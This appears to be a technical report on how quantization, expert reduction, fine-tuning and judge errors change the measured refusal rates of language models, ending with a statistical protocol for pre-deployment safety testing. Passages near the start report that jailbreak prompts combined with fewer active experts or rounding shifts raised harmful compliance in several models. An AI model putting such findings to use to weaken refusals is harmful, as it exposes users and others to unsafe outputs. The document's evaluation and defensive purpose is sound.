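A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. An operator can also speed up such a model by running fewer experts per token than usual. In vLLM, this requires changing one setting.

In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept about two thirds of the selected experts in seven models. With a jailbreak prompt that discourages refusal, compliance rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. Rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order moved no rate by more than 2.75 points, so these rises are well outside the noise.

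How compression affects compliance depends on the model and the prompt. Under a jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance rate rose by 13.6 points after compression, based on human labels and counting only clearly harmful answers. Its rate on plain requests didn't change. Moonlight and Qwen3 complied less under the same jailbreak after compression.

Of the 101 answers that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. This brought the three rises down to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at moderate load. Using fewer experts may bring little gain on a busy server. It made generation 15% to 28% faster with eight requests at a time, but with 128 it was at most 5% faster on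 four of the six models timed.

### Do shrinking margins explain the flips?

Kaya cites a study of 16 language models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, which found that quantization shrinks the margins between competing answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

Here *m* is the margin before compression, *m′* is the margin after it, and *c* is usually below 1. If *b* is zero, no margin changes sign, so greedy answers stay the same, but sampled answers can still change. If *c* is 0.8, for example, a refusal margin of 2 shrinks to 1.6, and the chance of compliance at temperature 1 rises from 12% to 17%. Greedy answers change only if *b* moves some margins across zero. With *c* still at 0.8 and *b* at −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 flips to compliance.

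Shrinkage alone can't explain Kaya's results, where the effect reversed direction when the rounding error did. The formula could fit these results if *b* changes sign with the error. Up to a third of Llama's shift may have come from a part of the effect that didn't reverse, and shrinkage could have contributed to that part.

Other measurements are inconclusive. *HiFA4* (2026) found that calculating attention in 4 bits narrowed the gap between the top two logits even on questions the model still got right. *Sirius-Tiamat* compressed a small model that chooses between fixed options, and found that margins mostly shifted downward by a constant and became noisier, instead of shrinking in proportion. The additive-noise formula that Shewale and colleagues tested assumes no shrinkage. For refusals, Kaya reports a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which random noise in the weights predicted too few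 flips, and the refusals with the weakest margins were the ones that broke.

All of these accounts predict that weak decisions flip first, and this seems well supported. In the smaller of the two Cloudflare classifiers that Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed, the model gave its top option less than 70% probability on 16.3% of questions. Those questions produced 98% of the flips in one 8-bit build and 86% in one 4-bit build. The 4-bit build also flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the original had been at least 90% confident, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that a decision will survive compression.

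### Quantizing a model after benign fine-tuning

Most of these experiments started from original chat models. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* comes closest to a firm's situation because it tested Med42-8B, a model fine-tuned for medicine. At 4 bits, the model's refusal rate for harmful medical requests had a relative drop of about 5%, compared with 18% for Qwen2.5 7B. This is a result from one model with broad medical training, so it is weak evidence about a model trained on a few thousand support tickets.

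Two other papers quantize fine-tuned models to repair them. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes models fine-tuned for one pass on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations, and reports that its repair kept the attack success rate low. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step itself to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. An attack success rate doesn't show which requests flip between refusal and compliance. No published study seems to have compared the same requests before and after ordinary quantization of a narrowly fine-tuned model.

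The margin formulas suggest that the effects of fine-tuning and compression could compound. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.4 again, values chosen only for illustration, compression raises the chance of compliance at temperature 1 from 0.25% to 1.2% for a request with a margin of 6. If fine-tuning has already cut the margin to 1, the same compression raises the chance from 27% to 40%.

Rounding to 4 bits can also remove part of the fine-tuning, as merging an adapter can, but the gaps between allowed values are much wider. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning moved a weight by 0.001, the weight has about a 90% chance of rounding to the same value as before and a 10% chance of moving by 0.01, ten times the intended change. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) studies a related problem in unlearning, which is training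 meant to remove knowledge from a model. As with merging, rounding could strengthen or weaken refusals.

Small changes from fine-tuning also produce largely new rounding errors. If every weight moves by a tenth of the gap between allowed values, and the weights are spread evenly within the gaps, the correlation between the old and new errors is only about 0.46. In Kaya's experiments, the direction of the shift depended on the specific errors, so a firm that retrains and compresses its model every month can't rely on last month's test of the 4-bit copy.

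The firm could preserve the adapter's small changes by keeping the adapter separate at 16 bits and compressing only the original model. The rounding errors would then also stay the same from month to month. But unless the firm trained the adapter on the compressed model, the adapter would be applied to a slightly different model from the one used in training, so the firm would still need to test the combined model's refusals.

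## How much apparent instability comes from the judge

A fine-tuned or compressed model often words its answers differently from the original. A judge that is sensitive to wording can then label the two answers differently even though both are refusals. Most of the label changes that Kadadekar reviewed by hand, for example, were scoring errors. A measured flip rate therefore includes some labeling errors, and the number depends on the judge.

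### What each kind of judge measures

The simplest judge is a keyword list, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A refusal classifier is a model trained to detect refusals. SORRY-Bench's judge was trained on 2,640 hand-labeled request-answer pairs to decide whether an answer directly helps with the request. A harm classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks a text against a list of hazards, including crime, defamation and sexual content. A general language model can judge refusals or harm if a prompt sets out the rules. Under one prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), harmful content after an opening disclaimer counts as an answer, not a refusal. People can follow the same rules, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

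Refusal and harmfulness are separate properties of an answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues give an example in which a user claims to have killed a friend and asks how to destroy the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B said that it couldn't help, then gave tips on cleaning the clothes without raising suspicion. A keyword list would count this as a refusal, but Llama Guard labeled it unsafe. After fine-tuning on true-or-false questions, the model answered only "FALSE", which neither refuses nor helps, but Llama Guard labeled that unsafe too.

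Judges seem to agree more about refusal than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two language models label the answers of 21 chat models as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' refusal rates on harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their unsafe compliance rates on harmful requests correlated at only 0.356. One judge found unsafe compliance in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the other in 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

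*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three alternative judges matched the main ones on 94% to 95% of refusal labels but only 85% to 91% of compliance labels. Both papers measured refusal on harmless requests and compliance on harmful ones, so the difference may arise partly because answers to harmful requests are harder to label in general.

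### One-word answers after narrow training

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks: Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice school science), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They trained each model on each task with four LoRA settings, using rank 16 or 64 on a few or all of the suitable layers, for five passes over the data. They then tested each resulting model on 1,840 unsafe requests from four test sets. Llama Guard 3 8B judged whether the responses were harmful, and SORRY-Bench's classifier judged whether they complied with the requests.

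The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. For each task with checkable answers, it shows the model version with the highest task accuracy, which is the one a firm would probably release.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
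| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Fine-tuning on ARC trained the models to answer with a single letter, and many of them also answered harmful requests that way. BoolQ had a similar effect, with single words. Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe, probably because they look nothing like the conversations it was trained on. Such labels help explain why both Qwen models appear to have lost much of their safety after ARC.

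The researchers also measured each answer's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to the small model GPT-2. Across the versions of Qwen3 4B, higher perplexity went with a higher harm rate. They conclude that Llama Guard wrongly classified a loss of ability as a loss of safety. They didn't have people relabel these answers, so it isn't clear how much of the 48.7% is real. A single letter can't explain how to make a weapon, but a one-word answer can be harmful, for example if a model answers "True" to a bigoted question.

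Incoherent answers can also distort tests of repair methods. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a trained adapter to protect refusals, cut the ARC-trained Qwen3 4B's harm rate from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%. It also made the model's answers more coherent, and that alone may account for part of the apparent gain in safety.

The two judges sometimes disagreed even about ordinary text. After Alpaca training, compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, because a model can comply with a request in a harmless way. In Llama 3.2 1B, the harm rate fell between the first and fifth pass while compliance rose overall. Results also depended on which requests were used. After GSM8K training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the other test sets.

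This problem is worst for narrow tasks with restricted outputs. Suppose a firm trains a model to sort support tickets by replying with one of ten category names. When asked how to poison someone, the model may reply "billing". SORRY-Bench wouldn't count that as compliance, so the model could get a perfect score without refusing anything. Llama Guard might label the same reply unsafe, and the label could change if the model replies "returns" on the next run. Neither judge would show whether the model still refuses when it writes full sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the training task, so that the model has a meaningful choice within the outputs it has learned.

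### When the judge's error changes with the model

A judge's mistakes don't always spoil a comparison. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge work out when they do. Let π be a model's true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and *c* the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The measured refusal rate is

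m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If *s* and *c* are the same for two models, the measured change is (*s* + *c* − 1) times the true change. With *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, a true drop of 10 points is measured as a drop of 7. A judge better than chance can therefore shrink the change but can't create or reverse it.

If *s* or *c* differs between the models, the measured refusal rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after fine-tuning, but words its refusals differently afterwards. If *s* falls from 0.98 to 0.80 and *c* is 1, the measured refusal rate falls from 88% to 72%. Fine-tuning on a house style could easily have this effect, because it is meant to change the model's wording.

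Abbas and colleagues measured these errors in eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models gave short greedy answers to 520 harmful requests. Two annotators, who didn't know which model or number format had produced each answer, labeled 90 of these answers and ten answers to safe prompts. The table compares the automatic judges with the final human labels on the answers to harmful requests.

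| Judge | Looks for | Share it found | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Refusals | 33.3% | 68.2% |
| Corrected keyword list | Refusals | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | Refusals | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | Harmful answers | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Harmful answers | 57.1% | 48.5% |

The original keyword list missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and searched only the first 200 characters of each answer. The sample overstates how often these faults mattered, because the researchers deliberately included 20 affected answers and many others on which the judges disagreed. Across all answers to harmful requests, the original list flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected one.

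Pooled over the eight models, the corrected keyword list recorded 4.7 points fewer refusals at 4 bits than at 16 bits. To estimate how much of this drop was real, the researchers sorted all the answers into four groups by how the keyword list and Llama Guard had classified them, then extrapolated the human labels in each group to the whole group. By this estimate, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. About 1.0 point of the recorded drop came from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 points came from refusals that the list had missed. A firm that treated the whole recorded drop as harmful answers would have overstated the rise in harmful compliance by about 80%.

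That estimate assumes that human labelers would give the answers in each group the same mix of labels at both precisions. If the share of harmful answers within each group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harm would disappear, and the human sample is too small to rule this out. The drop in refusals is better supported. WildGuard's labels show a similar drop of 4.2 points, and the direction of the change matches the corrected list's in all eight models.

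### How labeling errors become flips

Suppose a model refuses every request on two runs, and the judge mislabels 4% of its answers independently on each run. A request changes label if the judge makes a mistake on exactly one of the two answers, which happens for

2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7%

of requests. Over five runs, about 18% would change label at least once, and over twenty runs, 56%. The measured compliance rate would stay near 4% throughout. A firm would see many flips and almost no rate shift, the same pattern that a real but balanced instability produces.

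Real errors are less evenly spread. If each request has its own error probability *e*, the expected flip rate between two runs is twice the average of e(1 − e). For a given average error, this rate is highest when *e* is the same for every request. If a judge is always right on 92% of requests and guesses on the other 8%, its average error is still 4%, but two runs disagree on only 4% of requests. If it mislabels the same 4% every time, it causes no flips.

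Some errors vary because the judge is random. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer, then repeated the question at temperature 0. Most models almost never changed their verdicts, but three, including GPT-4o, changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of them. In earlier tests summarized in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two good answers at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. Choosing between two similar answers is probably harder than recognizing a refusal, but Larsen's judge also gave different labels to identical text. A firm can avoid this kind of false flip by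 judging each distinct text once and reusing the label.

A deterministic judge always gives the same text the same label, so it can create a false flip only between responses that are worded differently. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that one safety classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

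They also had a language model paraphrase answers without changing the meaning. At least one paraphrase changed Llama Guard 3 8B's label for 83% of the answers it had labelled with low confidence, but for only 0.25% of those it had labelled safe with high confidence. Labels for clear refusals are therefore fairly stable as long as the refusals are written in an ordinary style. IBM's Granite Guardian 8B changed its label for 0.06% of high-confidence safe answers after ordinary paraphrasing, but for 18.9% after rewriting in styles such as legalese and pirate talk. A judge's labels may therefore be less reliable for a firm whose fine-tuned model has an unusual house style.

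Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to DeepSeek-V3 five times each at temperature 0. Although 98% of the repeated answers differed in wording, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never changed its verdict on whether an answer was unsafe. A good judge may add few false flips when the same model rewords its answers.

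Small numerical changes can alter both the wording of an answer and its label. Abbas and colleagues changed the order in which SmolLM2-1.7B received the 520 requests, which also changed which requests were batched together. At 16 bits, 92% of the answers stayed identical and one keyword label changed. At 8 bits, 4% stayed identical and 35 labels changed, but compression raised the overall refusal rate by a similar amount in both orders (9.2 and 10.0 points). Some of those 35 changes could be rewordings that the keyword list handled differently.

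A firm that edits its judge's instructions between two tests can create a much larger shift. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers using twelve prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's moved by only 2.1 points. The effect was largest for copyright requests, at 39.6 points, and absent for harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was right. But it suggests that the high instability Larsen found for copyright requests may partly reflect a judge's difficulty in deciding what counts as harm.

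### Checking the labels

The first check is whether the answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores but don't propose a cut-off. For a model trained to give category names, counting one-word answers would probably work just as well and be easier to interpret.

A second judge of a different kind can expose errors that the first makes consistently. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B on 200 harmful requests, each preceded by a long stretch of filler text, first with the full KV cache and then with about 70% of it deleted. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword matching, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier. A human reviewer agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 answers where the two judges disagreed. Most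 of these were refusals without a stock phrase.

The gap between the judges was even larger for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, where the refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% under keyword matching but stayed at 100% under the classifier. On another set of requests, Qwen's refusal rate fell by about 4.5 points under both judges, so a second judge can also provide evidence that a change is real.

Two judges of the same kind may share a weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges which of two answers was safer, when the only difference was an apology at the start of one. Most of the judges strongly preferred the answer with the apology. Panels of several models reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The bias matters for fine-tuned models that apologize and then comply, as some of Guo and colleagues' models did.

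Human review shows which way a judge tends to be wrong. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labeled 500 answers from models that accept audio, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly called 43 safe answers unsafe and 3 unsafe answers safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless advice, such as why the request was dangerous. In Zhou and colleagues' blind check of 185 answers, the judge and a person agreed closely. Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for refusal and 0.86 for unsafe compliance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

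High accuracy on a small sample isn't enough to trust a low flip rate. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) was right on 118 of 120 examples (98.33%). Independent errors at that rate would still produce flips on 3.3% of requests, which is within the range that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found in repeated greedy runs.

Reviewers should therefore check the requests whose label changed and a random sample of those whose label didn't. Suppose a judge's labels change on 60 of 1,000 requests, and reviewers find that 20 of these flips are real. They also check 100 of the 940 unchanged requests and find two real flips that the judge missed, which suggests about 19 missed flips among all 940. The best estimate of the flip rate is then 3.9%, compared with 6.0% from the judge and 2.0% from reviewing only the changed requests. This estimate is still rough, because two in 100 is compatible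 with anything from about 5 to 66 missed flips. The reviewers should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or whether the label changed.

A separate label for partial answers means the judge doesn't have to force the hardest cases into refusal or compliance. Counting partial answers as refusals more than halved Larsen's average flip rate, so if a firm uses only two labels, its results may reflect how it classifies partial answers as much as how its model behaves. Partial answers remain hard to classify even with their own label. Abbas and colleagues' two annotators used four categories and reached a kappa of only 0.38 before resolving their disagreements. Merging the categories into refusal and everything else raised it only to 0.425.

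## Testing refusal variance before deployment

Before a firm tests a fine-tuned model, it should decide whether it is approving only that model's weights or also the training recipe that produced them. If it trains once and ships those weights, only their behavior matters. If it retrains every month on new tickets, it also needs to know what the next run is likely to produce, so it has to test the recipe over several runs.

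Fraser and colleagues make a similar distinction between repeatability, which is whether safety scores stay the same when the same model answers again, and reproducibility, which is whether they stay the same after a minor change in training, such as a new seed. A firm that ships one set of weights needs only repeatable scores.

Each new set of weights needs its own test, even if the training recipe has already been tested. One of the three Qwen3 14B models that Cao and colleagues trained on programming tasks was far less safe than the other two. A firm can use an average over past runs to estimate roughly how often to expect a bad model, but not to tell whether this month's model is one.

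One training job can also produce several sets of weights. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each of the last three passes over the data, and Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the resulting checkpoint if it passes a safety evaluation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla et al.) found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. A test of the last checkpoint therefore doesn't show how an earlier one will behave.

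A firm might instead train five models with different random seeds and ship the one with the lowest measured compliance rate. This is reasonable, but the chosen model will look safer than it is. If all five models were equally safe and each measurement had a random error of 2 points, the lowest rate would be about 2.3 points too low on average. The firm should test the chosen model again, preferably on new requests.

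### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI automatically tests every finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a preset pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail. The job's record lists the failed categories for the customer.

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company's fine-tuning service checks the training data first and stops the job if it finds violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too common. Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service stores only whether the model is deployable.

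Neither company's description mentions repeated answers, several training seeds or a margin of error, and neither gives the thresholds. A firm learns that its model passed, but not by how much. Fraser and colleagues' five GPT-4o-mini models all became available after OpenAI's check, yet their safety scores varied widely.

A model can also pass or fail a single test run by luck. Suppose a category has 100 test requests, the model has a 5% chance of complying with each, and the provider blocks any model that complies with more than five. The same model would pass 62% of the time.

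In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset passed, then failed with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so a fault in the check seems more likely than chance. Another customer's log, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows the service attempting a refusal test three times. Those attempts followed internal errors, so they were not repeated measurements of the model.

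Microsoft also offers a test that customers can run on their own applications. One GPT-4o model generates the attacks and another rates the risk from very low to high, according to Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note*. To compare two models with this test, a firm should save the generated requests and send the same ones to both. OpenAI also tells its customers to run their own evaluations. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own hardware has no provider to check the model.

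### A test in six steps

1. Freeze the serving stack. Use the weights, number format, engine, chat template, system prompt, temperature and length limit that customers will get, and record them all.
2. Send the same requests to the original chat model under the same settings.
3. Include harmless and borderline requests to catch needless refusals, and ordinary task questions to catch a loss of ability.
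4. Sample each request repeatedly at the deployed temperature.
5. Repeat the test at a second batch size and after a restart. If the earlier steps used a different build from the one that will ship, repeat them on the shipped build.
6. Have people review the pairs of answers whose labels differ, and a random sample of the rest.

Before it sees any answers, the firm should write down what result would stop the release. Otherwise it could easily choose a rule that the model happens to pass. It should also keep some requests back for the final test. On Kaya's 200 development prompts, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B looked much more compliant than the original, but on 400 new prompts the difference was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

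Small settings matter in the first step. Kaya fixed the date in Llama's chat template so that prompts would not change from day to day. But Kaya stopped every answer at 128 tokens. In the bypass test, 85% of the answers from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 reached that limit. Many began like a refusal, started to comply and were then cut off. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated answers, compared with 12.9% of the complete ones. A firm that shortens test answers to save money may therefore get less reliable labels.

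### Choosing the requests

A firm can start with a public collection of harmful requests, but it should check that they are harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort requests by the user's intent, and its labels matched a manual check on only 78 of 100 requests. The firm should then add requests in its customers' languages and some in the format of its own task, since the earlier evidence suggests that a model can fail to refuse these even when it still refuses the requests in a standard benchmark.

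Harmless requests matter in testing because a model can reach a low compliance rate on harmful ones by refusing everything. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that if 60% of the training answers say "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of answers should say so in use, the model will probably refuse too much. A firm that adds refusal examples to repair its model could easily cause this over-refusal. XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, is useful for checking for it.

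The task questions can reveal whether a safety repair has made the model worse at its intended task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on science questions, the safest version gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time instead of 10.8%, but its accuracy on the science questions fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. A firm that tested only safety would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

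Ordinary questions also help explain changes in refusal between serving conditions, so Kadadekar included capability questions. If the labels for the answers to these questions change as often as the refusal labels, the new condition is probably affecting all answers, not refusals in particular.

### Changing the conditions

Kadadekar recommends testing quantization before batching, because quantization usually has a much larger effect. If the 4-bit build fails, there is little point in testing it at another batch size.

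Greedy decoding is the better starting point for the batch-size and restart tests, because sampling noise would hide small effects from the server. The firm should also check the server's logs to confirm that requests shared a batch.

If none of 440 labels changes at the second batch size, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.7%, which is above Kadadekar's corrected estimate of 0.16% for batching. A test of this size is good at finding large faults, such as a missing chat template, but it is too small to measure the effect of rounding reliably.

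The firm should then repeat the sampled test under any condition that changed more labels than a restart did. The restart result is the baseline here, as the 8-bit copy was when Kaya judged the 4-bit one.

### Reviewing the changed answers

Automatic labels can get the size of a change badly wrong. In Kaya's bypass test, Qwen2.5's 4-bit copy complied 6.2 points more often than the original, according to the judge's labels. Kaya then labeled every pair of answers that the judge had scored differently from each other, plus 25 random pairs from each group where both answers had received the same score. After weighting for this selection, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's labels had correctly shown an increase but missed many harmful answers.

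A second automatic judge can reduce the number of answers people need to read. When Larsen kept only the answers that two judges labeled the same way, the flip rate for two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the 9.3-point difference is judge error, but the filter also removes answers that are truly mixed, so the firm should have a person review the disputed answers rather than discard them.

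### Is the difference real?

Suppose each model gives one greedy answer to each request and, as before, *b* requests change from refusal to compliance after fine-tuning and *c* change the other way. McNemar's test looks only at these changed requests. If fine-tuning has no overall effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X counts heads in b + c fair tosses

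The value of *p* is capped at 1. If 14 requests change and 11 of them become compliant, *p* is 0.057. If 12 become compliant, it is 0.013. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 67 of Llama's labels changed after compression, 54 toward refusal and 13 toward compliance, and *p* was below one in a million.

McNemar's test requires one label per request from each model, so it doesn't suit repeated samples. For those, the firm can calculate each request's compliance rate under both models, subtract one from the other and average the differences. It can then estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which draws requests at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

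The bootstrap should draw whole requests, with all their answers, because ten answers to one request give less information about other requests than one answer to each of ten requests. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time, and half of the variance lies between requests. With ten answers to each of 440 requests, the standard error is about 1.1 points. Treating all 4,400 answers as independent would give 0.45 points and make the result look more than twice as precise as it is. Answers to rewordings of one question are also correlated, so Kaya grouped SORRY-Bench results by their 120 underlying questions.

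A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Kaya built a full-precision model with the same rounding errors as Qwen2.5's 4-bit copy, so the two should have behaved almost identically. On the first 150 requests, compliance rose by 4.7 points in the 4-bit copy and by only 0.7 in the full-precision model. On all 562 requests, it rose by 6.2 and 4.8 points. A firm that tested only the first 150 requests could have concluded that the rounding errors don't affect compliance.

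To claim that two models are equally safe, the firm needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. Kaya chose 5 points in either direction and counted two models as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay inside that range. Qwen3 4B passed in the bypass test under the judge's labels, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.4, but did not pass under the human labels, where the interval ran from −10.8 to +0.3.

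Five points is too generous for many firms. If the original model complies with 1% of harmful requests, this margin would allow nearly 6%. A smaller margin needs many more requests. If a share *f* of labels flips between the two models and the margin is δ, the number of requests for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, when there is truly no shift, is roughly

N ≈ 8.6 × f / δ²

If 10% of labels flip, a 5-point margin needs about 340 requests and a 2-point margin needs about 2,100. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, which is enough for a 2-point margin only if about 2% of labels flip.

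Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kaya used Holm's correction, which holds the smallest p-value to a stricter limit than 5% and relaxes the limit step by step for the others. One 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied 2.8 points less often than the original (*p* = 0.027), but the difference wasn't significant after correction, and an 8-bit copy made with different software showed no such shift. The correction also makes real problems easier to miss, so if a condition looks dangerous before correction but not after, the firm should collect more answers for it.

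### How many answers per request?

If a model complies with a request with probability *p*, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of compliance per answer | Seen in 10 answers | Seen in 100 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost certain | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

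If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, ten sampled responses will usually all be refusals. Larsen's advice to use ten responses or fewer is for finding the majority label, which is a much easier task.

The same formula limits what a firm can conclude from seeing no compliance at all. If a model refuses a request all 100 times, its true compliance rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would refuse 100 times in a row almost 5% of the time. In general, if none of *n* answers comply, the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate is about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 answers, all of them refusals.

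The answers must also be independent. A server that reuses the same sampling seed may return the same text every time, in which case 100 answers provide little more information than one. Testing too few distinct requests can also hide compliance. Suppose a model always complies with 10% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. A test that puts ten requests to it ten times each has a 35% chance of including none that the model complies with. The firm would then see 100 refusals despite the 10% compliance rate.

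If a model never complies in ten responses to each of 440 requests, its average compliance rate on those requests is at most about 0.07%. But it could still comply with any one of them up to 26% of the time, which may be acceptable for a rude joke but not for a request about nerve gas.

Sampling 300 responses to every request would be wasteful, so the firm can sample in two rounds. In the first, it samples ten responses to every request. In the second, it samples 300 responses to each of the 30 or so most dangerous requests, regardless of their first results. If the firm also resamples requests the model refused only some of the time, it should calculate their refusal rates from the new responses only, because requests chosen for a bad first result will tend to look better the second time.

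### How many training runs?

Sampling more answers can't compensate for too few training runs. Suppose the compliance rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across runs of the same fine-tuning recipe. If a firm trains once and uses the result to estimate the recipe's average, its typical error is 4 points, however many answers it samples. Averaging five runs reduces this to 4/√5, or about 1.8 points.

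In a real test, the choice of requests and the sampling of answers add to the error. With *R* runs, *Q* requests and *S* answers per request in each run, the variance of the average is roughly

(variance between runs)/R + (variance between requests)/Q + (variance between answers)/(R × Q × S)

This leaves out one term, which accounts for different runs tending to fail on different requests. That term also shrinks as *R* and *Q* grow. The table uses 440 requests, the 4-point spread between runs, and the same variances between requests and between answers as the bootstrap example.

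| Training runs | Answers per request | Total answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 440 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 10 | 4,400 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 44,000 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2,200 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 1 | 8,800 | 1.4 points |

The firm can estimate the fine-tuning recipe's average refusal rate better with 2,200 answers from five training runs than with 44,000 answers from one. It still needs to sample several answers to each request from the model it ships, because one answer per request gives little information about that model's rare failures.

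A standard deviation of 4 points is a fairly pessimistic assumption for a narrow task. The typical gaps between Cao and colleagues' seeds suggest less than 1 point after training on maths or exam questions, and about 4 points after general instruction data. But a firm can't be sure beforehand which figure will apply, and OLMo's result on maths problems shows that a narrow task can behave like the general data.

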